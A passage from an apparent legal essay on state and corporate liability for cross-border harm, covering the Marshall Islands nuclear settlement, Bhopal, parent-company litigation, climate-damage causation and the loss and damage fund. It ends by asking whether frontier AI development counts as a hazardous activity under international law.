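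The property awards were far larger. The tribunal awarded the people of Enewetak $386 million, with $244 million for the lost use of their land (including interest), $108 million for cleaning and restoring it, and $34 million for hardship in exile. Appraisers valued the lost use by estimating the rent the land would have earned, then subtracting earlier payments and the value of the atoll where the people had lived instead. For hardship, the tribunal allowed $4,500 per person for each of the sixteen worst years and $3,000 for each of the other seventeen.

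The Congressional Research Service accepted the method for valuing lost use in principle but thought the results were too high. The rents in the sample came mostly from leases at a rate the Marshallese government had fixed, $2,500 an acre from 1979, whereas average rents earlier in the 1970s had been below $600. The appraisers also counted rent on land that the bombs had destroyed. The cleanup cost depended on a disputed safety standard. The tribunal used a limit of 15 millirems of radiation a year, while the American government considered 100 safe.

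In all, the tribunal awarded more than $91 million for personal injuries and $2.3 billion for property damage, according to Briscoe (2025), in *Revisiting the Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal*. The money covered very little of this:

| Awards | Amount awarded | Money available or paid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All awards, against the whole original fund | $2.39 billion | $150 million | 6.3% |
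| All awards, against the part reserved for them | $2.39 billion | $45.75 million | 1.9% |
| Personal injuries, paid by the end of 2004 | $87 million | $71.7 million | 82% |
| Enewetak property, paid by 2006 | $386 million | $1.7 million | 0.4% |

The criticisms of the awards are reasonable, but they cannot explain the whole gap between the awards and the original fund. Even if the property awards were five times too high, the corrected total would be $460 million, about three times the fund.

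The tribunal paid injury awards in instalments as money became available, and the fund was empty by 2009. More than 40 per cent of the recipients died before receiving the full amount.

### Attempts to reopen the settlement

The "changed circumstances" clause of the Section 177 agreement allows the Marshall Islands to ask Congress for more money if injuries come to light that nobody could reasonably have identified by 1986 and that make the settlement "manifestly inadequate". But Congress does not have to provide any.

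The Marshall Islands submitted such a request in 2000, for about $3.3 billion over fifty years. It included $949 million in unpaid property awards to Bikini and Enewetak, and $45 million a year for health care. The Marshallese government cited American records, declassified in the early 1990s, which indicated that fallout had spread more widely than the government had known. It also cited the fund's poor returns and newer research that put the safe dose of radiation lower.

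In 2004 the State Department concluded that nothing in the request met the terms of the clause. It disputed the Marshallese account of the fallout and said that most of the historically inhabited northern islands could be resettled under certain conditions. The State Department has the better reading of the clause on the fund's returns, because poor stock market returns are not a newly discovered injury. Its position on the fallout is weaker, because the Marshallese could hardly have assessed in 1986 what was in records that the United States was still keeping secret. As of 2024 Congress had not acted on the request.

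American courts have not helped the islanders either. In 1987 one dismissed their lawsuits, holding that nobody could judge the settlement until the tribunal had finished its work. An appeals court agreed in 1988 that it should not intervene on "mere speculation" that the money would fall short. The people of Bikini had meanwhile dropped their appeal in exchange for $90 million. They sued again after the tribunal's awards went largely unpaid, and in 2009 an appeals court ruled against them. According to OHCHR, the courts dismissed these cases for lack of jurisdiction under the Section 177 agreement.

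The United States and the Marshall Islands renewed the compact in 2023, and new agreements took effect in May 2024. They provide economic aid until 2043, including $5 million for a museum and research facility and $10 million to make documents about the tests easier to use. They leave the Section 177 agreement unchanged, and OHCHR notes that they are not presented as reparations.

The United States maintains that the 1986 settlement was full and final, and says it has provided about $850 million to the affected communities, counting payments before 1986. Marshallese officials answer that much of this money paid for American radiation research and did not directly help the people exposed to radiation. President Hilda Heine told the United Nations in 2024 that the country had never received an official apology, according to Global Voices' *Marshall Islands demands justice for US nuclear testing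 in the Pacific* (2024).

The dispute returned to the United Nations Human Rights Council in October 2026. Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026) reports that the Marshallese delegation asked what justice was possible when those responsible said that "the matter is settled and that is final". The human rights office told the council that the settlement did not cover environmental degradation or harm to future generations. It urged the United States to declassify more records and suggested that the Trusteeship Council consider an apology. The United States, which had left the Human Rights Council the year before, did not take part. A week later the council, which cannot make the United States pay, agreed by consensus to continue technical help for the islands, according to PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push*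 (2026).

### The price of finality

There is a good case for letting a state buy a final settlement. It will offer more, and sooner, if it knows the bill will not keep growing, and victims may prefer a certain sum to decades in court. Japan's settlement worked for these reasons, and because the negotiators had a fairly complete account of that year's losses and Japan could refuse an offer that was too low.

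The Marshallese gave up all future claims before anyone had assessed the damage, and while the United States held much of the evidence. A better agreement would have paid an initial sum and let an independent body order further payments as the evidence improved. The tribunal could have done this if the United States had agreed to fund its awards. The actual agreement left any increase to Congress, which would have had to appropriate the money.

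Congress was more generous to Americans harmed by nuclear testing and uranium mining than to the Marshallese. It set aside $11 million for the Americans' compensation fund for 2001, but new claims soon exceeded that amount. Lawmakers then approved whatever was needed to pay claims through the end of the year, and the fund paid out $108 million. These claimants, unlike the Marshallese, had representatives in Congress to press their case.

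## Bhopal and the responsibility of a company's home state

The people of Bhopal, like the Marshallese, settled for a fixed sum before all the victims had been counted. But their case falls outside the usual rule on cross-border harm, because the deadly gas leaked from an Indian company's plant into an Indian city. India was therefore both the state of origin and the state that suffered. The company's majority owner was based in the United States, and the plant's basic design came from there. The victims said that control came from there too. Bhopal therefore raises the question of whether the parent company's home state, meaning the country where it is based, owed the victims anything.

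### The leak and its victims

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas used to make pesticides, escaped from Union Carbide India Limited's plant in Bhopal. The wind carried it into the crowded huts next door and then into the densest parts of the city. An American company, Union Carbide Corporation, owned 50.9 per cent of Union Carbide India Limited.

Nobody knows exactly how many people died. Keenan (1986), the American judge who first handled the case, cited estimates of up to 2,100 deaths and more than 200,000 injuries in *In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster*. Official Indian records list 5,295 dead and 568,292 injured, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. JURIST's *Federal appeals court reinstates Bhopal water pollution lawsuit* (2008) reports that nearly 3,800 people were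 killed at the time and more than 15,000 died later from exposure. Part of the disagreement is over these later deaths, which are harder to attribute to the gas.

### How American courts sent the case to India

Lawyers filed 145 lawsuits in the United States on behalf of about 200,000 people. In March 1985 India gave its government the exclusive right to represent the victims, and the government also sued in New York. Union Carbide asked the court to dismiss all the suits under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, which lets a court decline a case within its jurisdiction if a court elsewhere is better placed to hear it.

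Keenan first had to decide whether Indian courts were adequate. The Indian government argued that they were not, and Union Carbide, an American company, argued that they were. The test was easy to pass, because under US Supreme Court precedent a less favourable law matters only if it amounts to "no remedy at all". The victims' expert, an American law professor, said India had about a tenth as many judges per person as the United States and almost no case law on accidents involving complex technology. Two senior Indian lawyers said for Union Carbide that India could give the case special priority and that the legal principles were well settled. Keenan ruled that the Indian courts were adequate.

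The next step was to compare the convenience of the two places for the parties, which led to a dispute over who had controlled the plant:

| Issue | The victims' account | Union Carbide's account |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The parent created the process design, and an engineer it assigned oversaw the details | The design was only a starting point, and Indian engineers did the detailed work, about 80 per cent of the hours |
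| Storage | The parent decided to store the gas in large quantities, despite a manager's warning | Nobody had ever proposed storing only small amounts |
| Training | The parent trained 40 of the plant's staff in West Virginia | More than 1,000 others trained only in Bhopal |
| Safety | Three of the parent's employees inspected the plant in 1982 and reported "major" concerns | The subsidiary had asked for the inspection and was responsible for acting on it |

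Judge Keenan found that most of the documents and nearly all the witnesses were in India, and that a New York court could not compel those witnesses to appear. He did not decide who was right. The location of evidence is a sensible basis for choosing a court but a poor guide to responsibility. If the parent company did overrule a warning about storage, that one decision mattered more to responsibility than thousands of pages of maintenance records.

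Finally, Keenan weighed the interests of the two countries. The victims and the church groups supporting them argued that American companies should not face a lower standard abroad than at home, and that a trial in New York would deter them from endangering people abroad. Keenan recognised the "moral danger" of a double standard, but gave more weight to India's interest in judging a plant that it had licensed and inspected. Although India's own government had chosen to sue in New York, Keenan wrote that keeping the case there would be "yet another example of imperialism".

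Keenan dismissed the lawsuits on three conditions. Union Carbide had to accept the jurisdiction of India's courts, pay whatever they finally awarded, and disclose evidence under the broad American rules. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 1987 but struck out the last two conditions, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987). The court reasoned that New York law already provided for the enforcement of most foreign judgments, and that both sides should have equal access to evidence. By then India, too, wanted to proceed in its own courts.

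### Absolute liability in the Oleum gas case

A year after Bhopal, oleum gas escaped from a Delhi factory owned by an Indian company, Shriram. The resulting case gave India's Supreme Court a chance to rewrite the law on industrial accidents while the Bhopal claims were still pending.

The existing rule came from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s that made people strictly liable for harm caused by dangerous things that escape from their land. Its exceptions include natural disasters, the acts of strangers and ordinary uses of land. In the Supreme Court of India's *M.C. Mehta and Anr. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1986), Chief Justice P. N. Bhagwati held that these exceptions did not suit a modern industrial economy. Under the ruling, a hazardous enterprise owes the community an absolute duty to ensure that nobody comes to harm, and it cannot escape that duty by delegating the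 work.

Bhagwati relied partly on the familiar argument that an enterprise that takes risks for profit should bear the cost of accidents as one of its overheads. His other main reason was that only the enterprise has the resources to discover the hazards and warn people about them. He added that compensation should rise with the enterprise's size and prosperity, so that it deters large companies as well as small ones.

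That last idea is hard to reconcile with the usual aim of compensation, which is to make good the victim's loss. Two people with identical injuries would receive different sums because one lived near a richer company. It also leaves open whether "the enterprise" includes a foreign parent, which the court did not have to decide in Shriram's case. The answer would have mattered greatly at Bhopal, where the subsidiary's assets were worth about 1 billion rupees (roughly $65 million) and the parent was a multinational.

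### The $470 million settlement

India sued Union Carbide in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989 the company agreed to pay $470 million, 14 per cent of that sum, without a finding that it was liable. The settlement was only a third more than the $350 million in a draft settlement that India had opposed in New York.

The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023) recounts why its judges had approved such a low figure. The victims needed money urgently, and India would have had to enforce any large judgment in the United States. American courts might have refused to enforce one based on absolute liability, the rule that gave victims their strongest claim in India, because American law recognised only strict liability.

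The settlement also rested on estimates that turned out to be far too low:

| Harm | Cases assumed in 1989 | Cases found by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 3,000 | 5,295 |
| Temporary disability | 20,000 | 35,455 |
| Minor injury | 50,000 | 527,894 |

Divided equally among everyone in the official records, $470 million comes to about $820 each. The victims eventually received more because the fund earned interest and the dollar rose against the rupee. The authorities paid out just over 30 billion rupees in two rounds, an average of about 53,000 rupees, or roughly $1,200 at the 2004 exchange rate. An Indian claims official calculated that this was nearly six times what road accident victims received. The comparison is a reasonable defence of the authorities who distributed the money, but it does less to justify the amount the company paid, since it measures an American multinational's debt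 by the compensation customary in a much poorer country.

In 1991 India's Supreme Court upheld the settlement but ruled that the government must cover any shortfall. It also told the government to insure at least 100,000 people who might fall ill later, but the government never did. In 2010 the government asked the court to make Union Carbide pay more. The Open University's *Bhopal 2023* puts the amount sought at over $1 billion.

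The court refused the government's request in March 2023. It held that a settlement is either valid or must be set aside, that only fraud could justify setting this one aside, and that India had not alleged any. The government had opposed earlier attempts by victims to reopen the case, and the court called the government's failure to buy insurance "gross negligence". The court also noted that 500 million rupees of the fund remained unspent. These are good reasons for refusing the government, but the victims had not made the government's mistakes. Under the 1991 ruling, Indian taxpayers must pay any further compensation.

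### The argument for a duty of the home state

The United States paid nothing for Bhopal, and neither the New York nor the Indian proceedings asked whether it should. The argument that it had a duty to regulate Union Carbide's conduct abroad has four premises:

1. A state must take due care to stop activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm in other countries.
2. When a company's headquarters chooses the design of a foreign plant, or decides how much poison it will store, the decision is an activity within the home state.
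3. Such decisions can foreseeably kill people abroad.
4. The home state can regulate them, often more easily than the country with the plant, because the managers and their files are within its reach.

If all four are true, the home state must supervise these decisions, and is responsible if it neglects to.

The first premise is established law, but the International Law Commission wrote its articles on prevention for activities whose physical effects reach another country. That description covers gas drifting across a border but not drawings sent from New York. Supporters of a home-state duty therefore need to extend the rule.

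Separate corporate personality is an objection to the second premise. In law, a company is a different person from its shareholders, who normally risk only the money they invested. Union Carbide said that it had dealt with its subsidiary at arm's length, much as it would have with an unrelated company. Dow, which bought Union Carbide in 2001, took the principle further in its *Government of India Curative Petition*, arguing that India's Supreme Court had no jurisdiction over it because it does not do business directly in India. The objection is strong against holding a parent liable for ownership alone. It is much weaker where the parent's own staff made the dangerous decision, because the parent is then answering for its own conduct.

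Sovereignty is a reason to doubt the fourth premise. Keenan thought it would be "sadly paternalistic" for an American court to evaluate Indian safety standards, because a country that badly needs pesticides may reasonably accept risks that a richer one would refuse. But the strength of this objection depends on what the home state demands. A law requiring every foreign plant to meet American standards would override India's choices, while one requiring parent companies to tell foreign regulators about known dangers would help India make them.

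The last objection is that India had duties of its own. It had approved the plant, restricted the use of foreign engineers, and issued licences that fill a five-page list. Its officials had also investigated after a leak killed a worker in 1981 and another accident injured many in 1982. India was clearly better placed than the United States to inspect the valves and to keep people from living right beside the factory. India's duty was therefore the primary one, but that doesn't rule out carelessness by the United States as well.

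Existing law does not go as far as this argument. According to the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011, human rights law generally neither requires states to regulate their companies' conduct abroad nor forbids them to. In 2017 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights went further, saying that states must take reasonable steps to prevent abuses abroad by companies they can control. Its comments are not binding, and the United States has never ratified the covenant that the committee oversees. The moral case for a home-state duty is sound for decisions that a parent company itself made, but a legal claim against the United States over Bhopal would probably have failed.

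### Parent companies in English courts

Victims have made more progress against parent companies than against home states. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a British mining group and its Zambian subsidiary over water pollution from a copper mine. The UK Supreme Court held that a parent can owe a duty of care to people living near a subsidiary's mine if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant operations. The court considered Zambia the natural place for a trial, but let the case proceed in England because the villagers probably could not have funded it or found a sufficiently experienced legal team in Zambia. Keenan had treated similar problems in India as obstacles that Indian courts could overcome.

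In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), which Nigerian communities brought over oil spills, the same court warned judges that until a parent company had disclosed its internal documents, they should not decide how much control it had exercised. In both cases, the court allowed the claims to go ahead without deciding whether the companies were liable.

A High Court judge took that further step on 14 November 2025, in a case about the Fundão dam in Brazil, which collapsed in 2015. The operator, Samarco, was a joint venture between the mining companies BHP and Vale. Sidley's *English High Court Finds BHP Liable in Landmark £36 Billion Fundão Dam* (2025) calls the judgment the first to hold a UK-based parent company liable for the actions of an overseas subsidiary. Linklaters' *English High Court rules in claimants favour in Brazilian dam liability judgment* reports that the judge found BHP negligent, and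 also strictly liable as a "polluter" because, with Vale, it was Samarco's controlling shareholder and "directing mind".

The case nearly ended as the Bhopal litigation did in New York. The High Court struck out the claims in 2020 because Brazil was the more appropriate place to hear them, as the law firm King & Spalding recounts. The Court of Appeal revived them in 2022 because the practical difficulties of suing in Brazil would have stifled access to justice.

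The BHP judgment is of limited use as a precedent because it rests on Brazilian law. English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, so BHP could appeal only by showing that the judge was plainly wrong. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal found the company "a world away" from meeting that test, according to Clifford Chance's *Where foreign law is fact, is appeal a fiction?* (2026).

None of the victims has yet won damages in the English case. Malay Mail (2026) reports that the trial to decide the amount should begin in April 2027, more than eleven years after the collapse. BHP says that about 240,000 claimants have already received compensation in Brazil and will drop their English claims, according to The Northern Miner's *BHP loses bid to appeal Brazil dam disaster ruling*. Parreiras (2026) reports in *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos* that the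 victims' side is also in court over which law firm represents the 442,000 people in the case.

The European Union has tried to prevent such disasters by regulating parent companies. Its 2024 due diligence directive requires large companies to look for and address serious harm to people and the environment in their operations, subsidiaries and supply chains. But in December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to delay compliance until July 2029. They also dropped the common EU rule that would have let victims sue for damages, so whether victims can sue depends on each country's own law.

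Both approaches put the cost on the company. The United Kingdom provides a court and EU governments will provide regulators, but none of these states has accepted a duty to pay foreign victims if the company cannot.

### Who controls the training of an AI model

The kinds of facts disputed in the Bhopal case would be easier to establish for a frontier AI developer. Staff at its headquarters in the host state decide how to train a model, which safety tests to run and when to release it, and most records of those decisions are normally kept there too. Union Carbide argued that a local subsidiary had designed its plant. It is hard to argue the same about a model, even if the developer rents computers abroad or sells through foreign subsidiaries.

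This removes much of the difficulty with the second premise. The host state would be regulating a company's own work within its own jurisdiction, so it would not have to disregard the separate legal status of a company in another country. It would also have little reason to worry about paternalism, since a safety rule for training in California does not govern how a factory in India is run. On liability, even Keenan's method of counting documents and witnesses would tend to favour a trial in the host state, although the evidence of injury would still be abroad.

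Control is less clear after a model's release. A foreign hospital may connect the model to equipment that the developer never tested, and the hospital's government may have approved this. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves, anyone can alter the model and run it without the developer's knowledge. The developer's home state could then argue, as Union Carbide did in its own defense, that the company supplied only a starting point and somebody else built the dangerous part.

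## Climate damage, shared causation and the loss and damage fund

Climate damage has many sources, whereas the fumes at Trail came from one smelter and the gas at Bhopal from one plant. Almost every state emits greenhouse gases, which mix in the atmosphere and expose every state to the resulting warming, though both emissions and harm differ greatly between states.

A recent flood in Nepal illustrates how shared causation makes it hard to hold any one state liable for climate damage. On 26 August 2026 a mountainside in the Himalayas collapsed and sent a torrent down the Trisuli valley. It killed more than 1,400 people in Nepal and China, and Nepal's government estimates that its recovery will cost $4.7 billion, as Arasu (2026) reports in *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery*. The research group World Weather Attribution found that warming had thinned the glaciers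 and thawed the frozen ground that helped hold the rock in place. Nepal has emitted very little. But if any one country had never burned coal or oil, most of the warming would still have happened, so every large emitter can argue that the mountainside would have collapsed even without its emissions.

### Claims against one state among many

Several governments made a version of that argument to the International Court of Justice before its 2025 opinion on climate change. They said that so many states had caused the injury, and so many had suffered it, that holding any one of them responsible was difficult or even impossible. The court disagreed in its opinion, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), and concluded that each injured state may separately invoke the responsibility of every state whose wrongful conduct has damaged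 the climate. An injured state does not have to pursue them all, so Nepal, for example, could choose a single large emitter.

A claimant state would first have to show that the emitting state had breached an obligation. The court stressed that the breach is the wrongful act, not the emissions themselves. A state could breach its obligations by, for example, failing to limit companies' emissions with the diligence that the duty to prevent harm requires, or failing to prepare the climate plan that the Paris Agreement demands.

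A state that sues one emitter over climate damage will not necessarily recover full compensation from it. Under the Space Liability Convention, a victim state can recover the full amount from any one of the launching states. For climate damage, however, the court pointed to its 2022 judgment on Uganda's conduct in the Congo, where it said that in some situations each actor should bear responsibility for only part of an injury. It left the method of division to future cases. The court also declined to say when the duty began, although emissions from before then broke no rule. Foster suggests asking when a prudent state would have acted, given what it knew and what it only suspected. A date in the 1960s would make far more of the older industrial countries' emissions potentially wrongful than a date in the 1990s.

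Foster also identifies a procedural obstacle, the Monetary Gold principle, under which the court will not decide a dispute if doing so means ruling on the legal interests of a state that is not taking part. This seems a minor problem when the only question is whether the accused state regulated its own industries. It becomes more serious when the judges have to divide the damage, because they may then need to decide how much of it came from breaches by absent states. The accused state must also have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

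A state that has not been harmed can also bring a claim, because the court held that every state has a legal interest in protecting the climate. It can demand that the wrongdoer stop or compensate the injured state, but it cannot demand compensation for itself. This might help a small country that is afraid to confront a major trading partner alone.

### The legal test for causation

The court separated responsibility from reparation. A state that breaches its climate obligations is responsible for the breach and must end it, even if nobody can trace any damage to it. Causation matters when someone claims compensation.

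Some governments told the court that causation was impossible to prove because climate change is so diffuse. Others wanted the court to presume it. The court rejected both positions and applied its ordinary test, under which the claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link from the breach to the loss. It divided the test into two parts:

1. Did human-caused climate change produce the event or trend?
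2. How much of the damage can the claimant trace to a particular state or group of states?

Science can often show whether human-caused climate change is responsible for a climatic event or trend, and the court accepted evidence linking human influence to increases in heatwaves, flooding and drought. The claimant must prove in each case how far the resulting damage can be attributed to a particular state or group of states. The court conceded that the link between a state's conduct and climate damage is "more tenuous" than for local pollution, but said it was not impossible to establish.

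If the amount of damage is uncertain, judges may exceptionally award a global sum based on fairness and the range the evidence supports. Foster takes this to mean that compensation may be possible even if nobody knows how much of a loss a given state's emissions caused, provided there is a core causal link. This reading is generous, because the court said that claimants must prove causation, which cannot be presumed, and the leniency it described concerns the extent of the damage. The Trail Smelter tribunal similarly estimated the value of lost crops but rejected claims without proof of harm.

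The word "attribution" causes confusion here because climate scientists use it to mean working out how much each factor contributed to an event, while international lawyers use it to mean treating conduct as the act of a state. A study might attribute 5 per cent of a flood to one country's emissions, but that country would still owe nothing under these rules if all of its emissions were lawful. A government that never submitted a climate plan is plainly in breach, even though no scientist could link that failure to a particular flood.

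### What scientists can trace to an emitter

For a long time, scientists could tell a court that climate change had made a heatwave worse, but not whose emissions were to blame. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) trace economic losses to the emissions of individual fossil fuel companies. They run a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then again without one company's emissions. The difference in global warming between the two runs is that company's contribution. They convert this into local changes in the temperature of the five hottest days of each year, then use data on past heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income.

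They estimate that extreme heat from the emissions of 111 producers cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a likely range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Saudi Aramco's emissions account for $2.05 trillion of that, about 7 per cent. Chevron's account for between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion, although they had raised the global temperature by only about 0.025°C by 2020. The losses fall most heavily on tropical regions, which have contributed least to the warming.

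These figures depend on how the study assigns emissions and which harms it counts. It attributes the emissions from burning fuel to the company that sold the fuel, and none to a power station's customers or the government that licensed the station. In a claim against states, the claimant would have to choose whether to count emissions where companies extract the fuel, where people burn it, or where they consume the goods made with it. The study also covers only heat, not floods or rising seas. Its upper estimate for Chevron is more than four times its lower one, though even the lower figure would be a very large bill.

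*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar approach to 213 individual heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and found that climate change had made every one hotter and more likely. The 180 largest fossil fuel and cement producers were responsible for about half of the added heat. Even the smallest of them, Elgaugol, emitted enough by itself to make 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in the late nineteenth-century climate.

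That last result shows that a small emitter cannot dismiss its contribution as physically meaningless, but it is less damning than it sounds. If an event had a one in ten billion chance of happening in a given year, a 10,000-fold increase raises the chance to one in a million, so the event would still almost certainly not happen that year.

Evidence of damage is weakest in the places that need it most. The study drew on the most widely used disaster database, in which only 9 of 226 heatwaves were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. Those regions have plenty of extreme heat, but most of it was never recorded as a disaster. A claimant from a country without good weather stations and death records will struggle to prove the damage, however much climate models improve.

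### Dividing the bill

Courts in many legal systems ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Callahan and Mankin's method tests this by removing one emitter and measuring what changes. But the damage attributed to each emitter in this way may not add up to the total damage. Suppose ten states have contributed equally to warming and damage rises with the square of the temperature increase. Removing any one of them cuts the warming by 10 per cent and the damage by 19 per cent. If each paid for the 19 per cent that would not have occurred without it, the victims would collect 190 per cent of their losses.

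The alternative is to make each emitter pay in proportion to its share of emissions. The cost of the Nepal flood can show how this might work. The $4.7 billion is the government's estimate, and the other figures are assumptions for illustration:

| Step | Assumption | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of recovery | Government estimate | $4.7 billion |
| Part due to warming | Warming tripled the risk, so it accounts for two-thirds | $3.13 billion |
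| One state's share of emissions | 10 per cent | $313 million |
| Part of those emissions that broke the law | One quarter | $78 million |

The 10 per cent is realistic for a very large emitter. Quilcaille and colleagues trace about that share of all human carbon dioxide emissions since 1850 to the 33 producers based in the United States. Climate science cannot supply the last step, which depends on what a diligent government would have done and when. That step removes three-quarters of the state's share. Under liability without fault it would not apply, and the state would owe $313 million.

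A proportional rule may not produce the debtors that most people expect. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) estimates each country's net liability for future damage from current emissions, subtracting the harm it suffers from the harm it does to others. The net debtors are mainly middle-income countries with carbon-intensive economies. Poor countries are net creditors because they are vulnerable, and rich ones because their losses have such a high monetary value. The choice of measure therefore needs care, because valuing losses in money tends to favour the owners of expensive property.

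### *Lliuya v. RWE*

A German court came close to applying the proportional method. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a glacial lake that has grown as the ice melts. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company with no power stations in Peru. He argued that RWE had produced 0.47 per cent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions and should pay the same share of the cost of protecting his home, or about €17,000. He later lowered the percentage to 0.38.

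The first court dismissed the case in 2016 because so many emitters had contributed that it saw no clear causal chain from RWE to the lake. On appeal, however, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm held on 28 May 2025 that a large emitter can in principle be liable under German property law for a threat to someone's home, even on another continent. Permits for its power stations do not protect the emitter from such a claim, and if it refuses to help remove the danger, a court can order it to pay a share of the cost in proportion to its emissions.

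Lliuya still lost. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next 30 years at about 1 per cent, and the judges did not consider that a concrete enough threat. They allowed no further appeal.

The ruling is useful authority against the argument that a contribution of less than half a per cent is too small to matter. Its weight is limited because the court did not need its views on liability to decide the case, and they do not bind courts elsewhere. It also concerned a company's liability under national law, so it does not establish that Germany owes Peru anything. The case took nine and a half years, including a visit by the judges to Peru, to resolve a dispute over €17,000, so few flooded households would be paid if each had to prove its case this way.

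### A fund that avoids the question of blame

Governments have tried to avoid such disputes by paying into a common fund. "Loss and damage" is the negotiators' term for the harm that climate change causes despite efforts to limit or adapt to it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has an article on the subject, but the governments that adopted the agreement also decided that this article does not "provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

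The court rejected the argument, made by some large emitters, that the climate treaties leave no room for claims under general international law. It accepted that the article creates no right to compensation, but found no sign that states had meant to exclude the ordinary rules of responsibility. Under the 2015 decision, a country therefore cannot base a claim on that article, but it can still rely on a breach of the duty to prevent harm.

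After decades of pressure from developing countries, governments agreed in 2022 to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage. A country can apply without showing who caused a disaster. No country is required to contribute, as the governing decisions only "urge" developed countries to provide support and encourage others to do so voluntarily. Developing countries argue that the treaties legally oblige richer states to provide climate finance, but the fund has no power to collect it.

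The results are visible in its accounts. Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*, reports that the fund had $474 million available in July 2026, against requests for $2.8 billion:

| Position in July 2026 | Amount | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for support | $2.8 billion | 100% |
| Resources available | $474 million | 17% |
| Set aside to meet requests, after the July board meeting | $342 million | 12% |
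| Signed contributions not yet paid | $128 million | 5% |
| Pledges without a signed agreement | $197 million | 7% |

Even if every government paid what it pledged, the fund could meet less than a third of the requests. Its co-chairs warned that it might run out of capital by the end of 2027. Palmuu writes that at the same July meeting, developed countries rejected a proposal for a high-level pledging event in 2026 and unsuccessfully opposed "urging" new contributions rather than encouraging them. Schalatek (2026) had warned in *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage* that even with good policies the fund could remain "a largely empty shell".

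Nepal's flood was the fund's first real test. Two Nepali ministers wrote to the fund five days after the disaster, and at an emergency meeting on 22 October the board provisionally set aside $21.6 million. According to Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance*, $1.6 million of this is for administration. The remaining $20 million is about 0.4 per cent of what Nepal needs, and roughly a quarter of what the one imaginary state in the calculation above would owe.

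CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026) describes this as a funding decision that still required final approval, though some news reports called it the fund's first payout. Nepal first had to submit a detailed proposal. Some board members reportedly insisted that the grant should set no precedent for other countries. American officials had the same worry about precedent when they paid Japan for the *Lucky Dragon*.

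The annual climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, which ended on 22 November, did not change the position much. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) describes how the text on the fund grew weaker with each draft. An early version called on developed countries for substantial new grants. A later one only recognised the importance of adequate and predictable resources, and the final decision omitted even that. Developing countries had also asked for a procedure to release money quickly after a disaster, which the European Union called micro-managing the board. When the conference closed, the Nepal money was still only provisionally set aside, and no country had received a grant from the fund for climate damage. The board was due to consider more requests in December.

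### Support for the law and reluctance to pay

In May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the court's opinion by 141 votes to 8. To win that majority, its supporters dropped a proposed register of damage. The register would have let countries record their losses while the evidence was fresh, though it would not have made anyone pay for them. Such records matter when whole regions are missing from the disaster statistics. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so the vote is better evidence that states support the court's view of the law than that they are willing to act on it.

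*Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) argues that governments consider what a court would decide if talks failed, so uncertainty about the law has strengthened the large emitters' bargaining position. On that theory, the opinion should have made them more generous, even though it is not binding. The fund's first full year since the opinion gives little support for this, though a year may be too short a test. A successful claim against one state would probably have more effect than another opinion.

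The same article points out that the climate-related compensation claims most likely to succeed at present are those of fossil fuel investors. Under investment treaties, a foreign oil company can take a government to arbitration when a new climate law reduces the value of the company's assets, and tribunals have awarded very large sums. States consented to those arbitrations in advance but have given no comparable consent to claims from people whose homes have flooded.

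The fund is still a valuable precedent in one respect, because it shows that governments can agree to help victims without settling who was at fault. That approach would suit any harm with many contributing causes. The fund's weakness is that contributions are optional. The oil spill fund also pays without proof of fault, but large oil importers in its member states have to finance it.

A similar levy for the climate could be very small. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so a charge of 7 cents a tonne would raise about $2.8 billion, enough to cover every request the fund had received by July. That is far less than the cost of all climate damage, since Nepal's recovery alone would cost more. But the small size of the charge suggests that the fund is short of money because nobody has to contribute, not because the first requests were unaffordable.

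## Whether frontier AI development counts as a hazardous activity

If the rules on hazardous activities cover frontier AI development, they require the host state to take care over it. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention set conditions rather than list activities, because the Commission expected new technology to make any list out of date. The activity must not be prohibited by international law, must take place under a state's jurisdiction or control, and must carry a risk of significant harm in another state. The harm must also come from the activity's "physical consequences", which is the condition that AI may not meet.

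### The conditions that AI meets

No treaty forbids companies from training or releasing powerful models. Jurisdiction is also fairly simple, because the articles apply both where an activity is planned and where it is carried out. If engineers in California design a model and train it on rented computers in Norway, both the United States and Norway have duties. The Commission expects states with overlapping jurisdiction to act jointly where appropriate.

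The condition of risk is met as well. Even an improbable disaster counts, provided that a properly informed observer would have noticed the danger.

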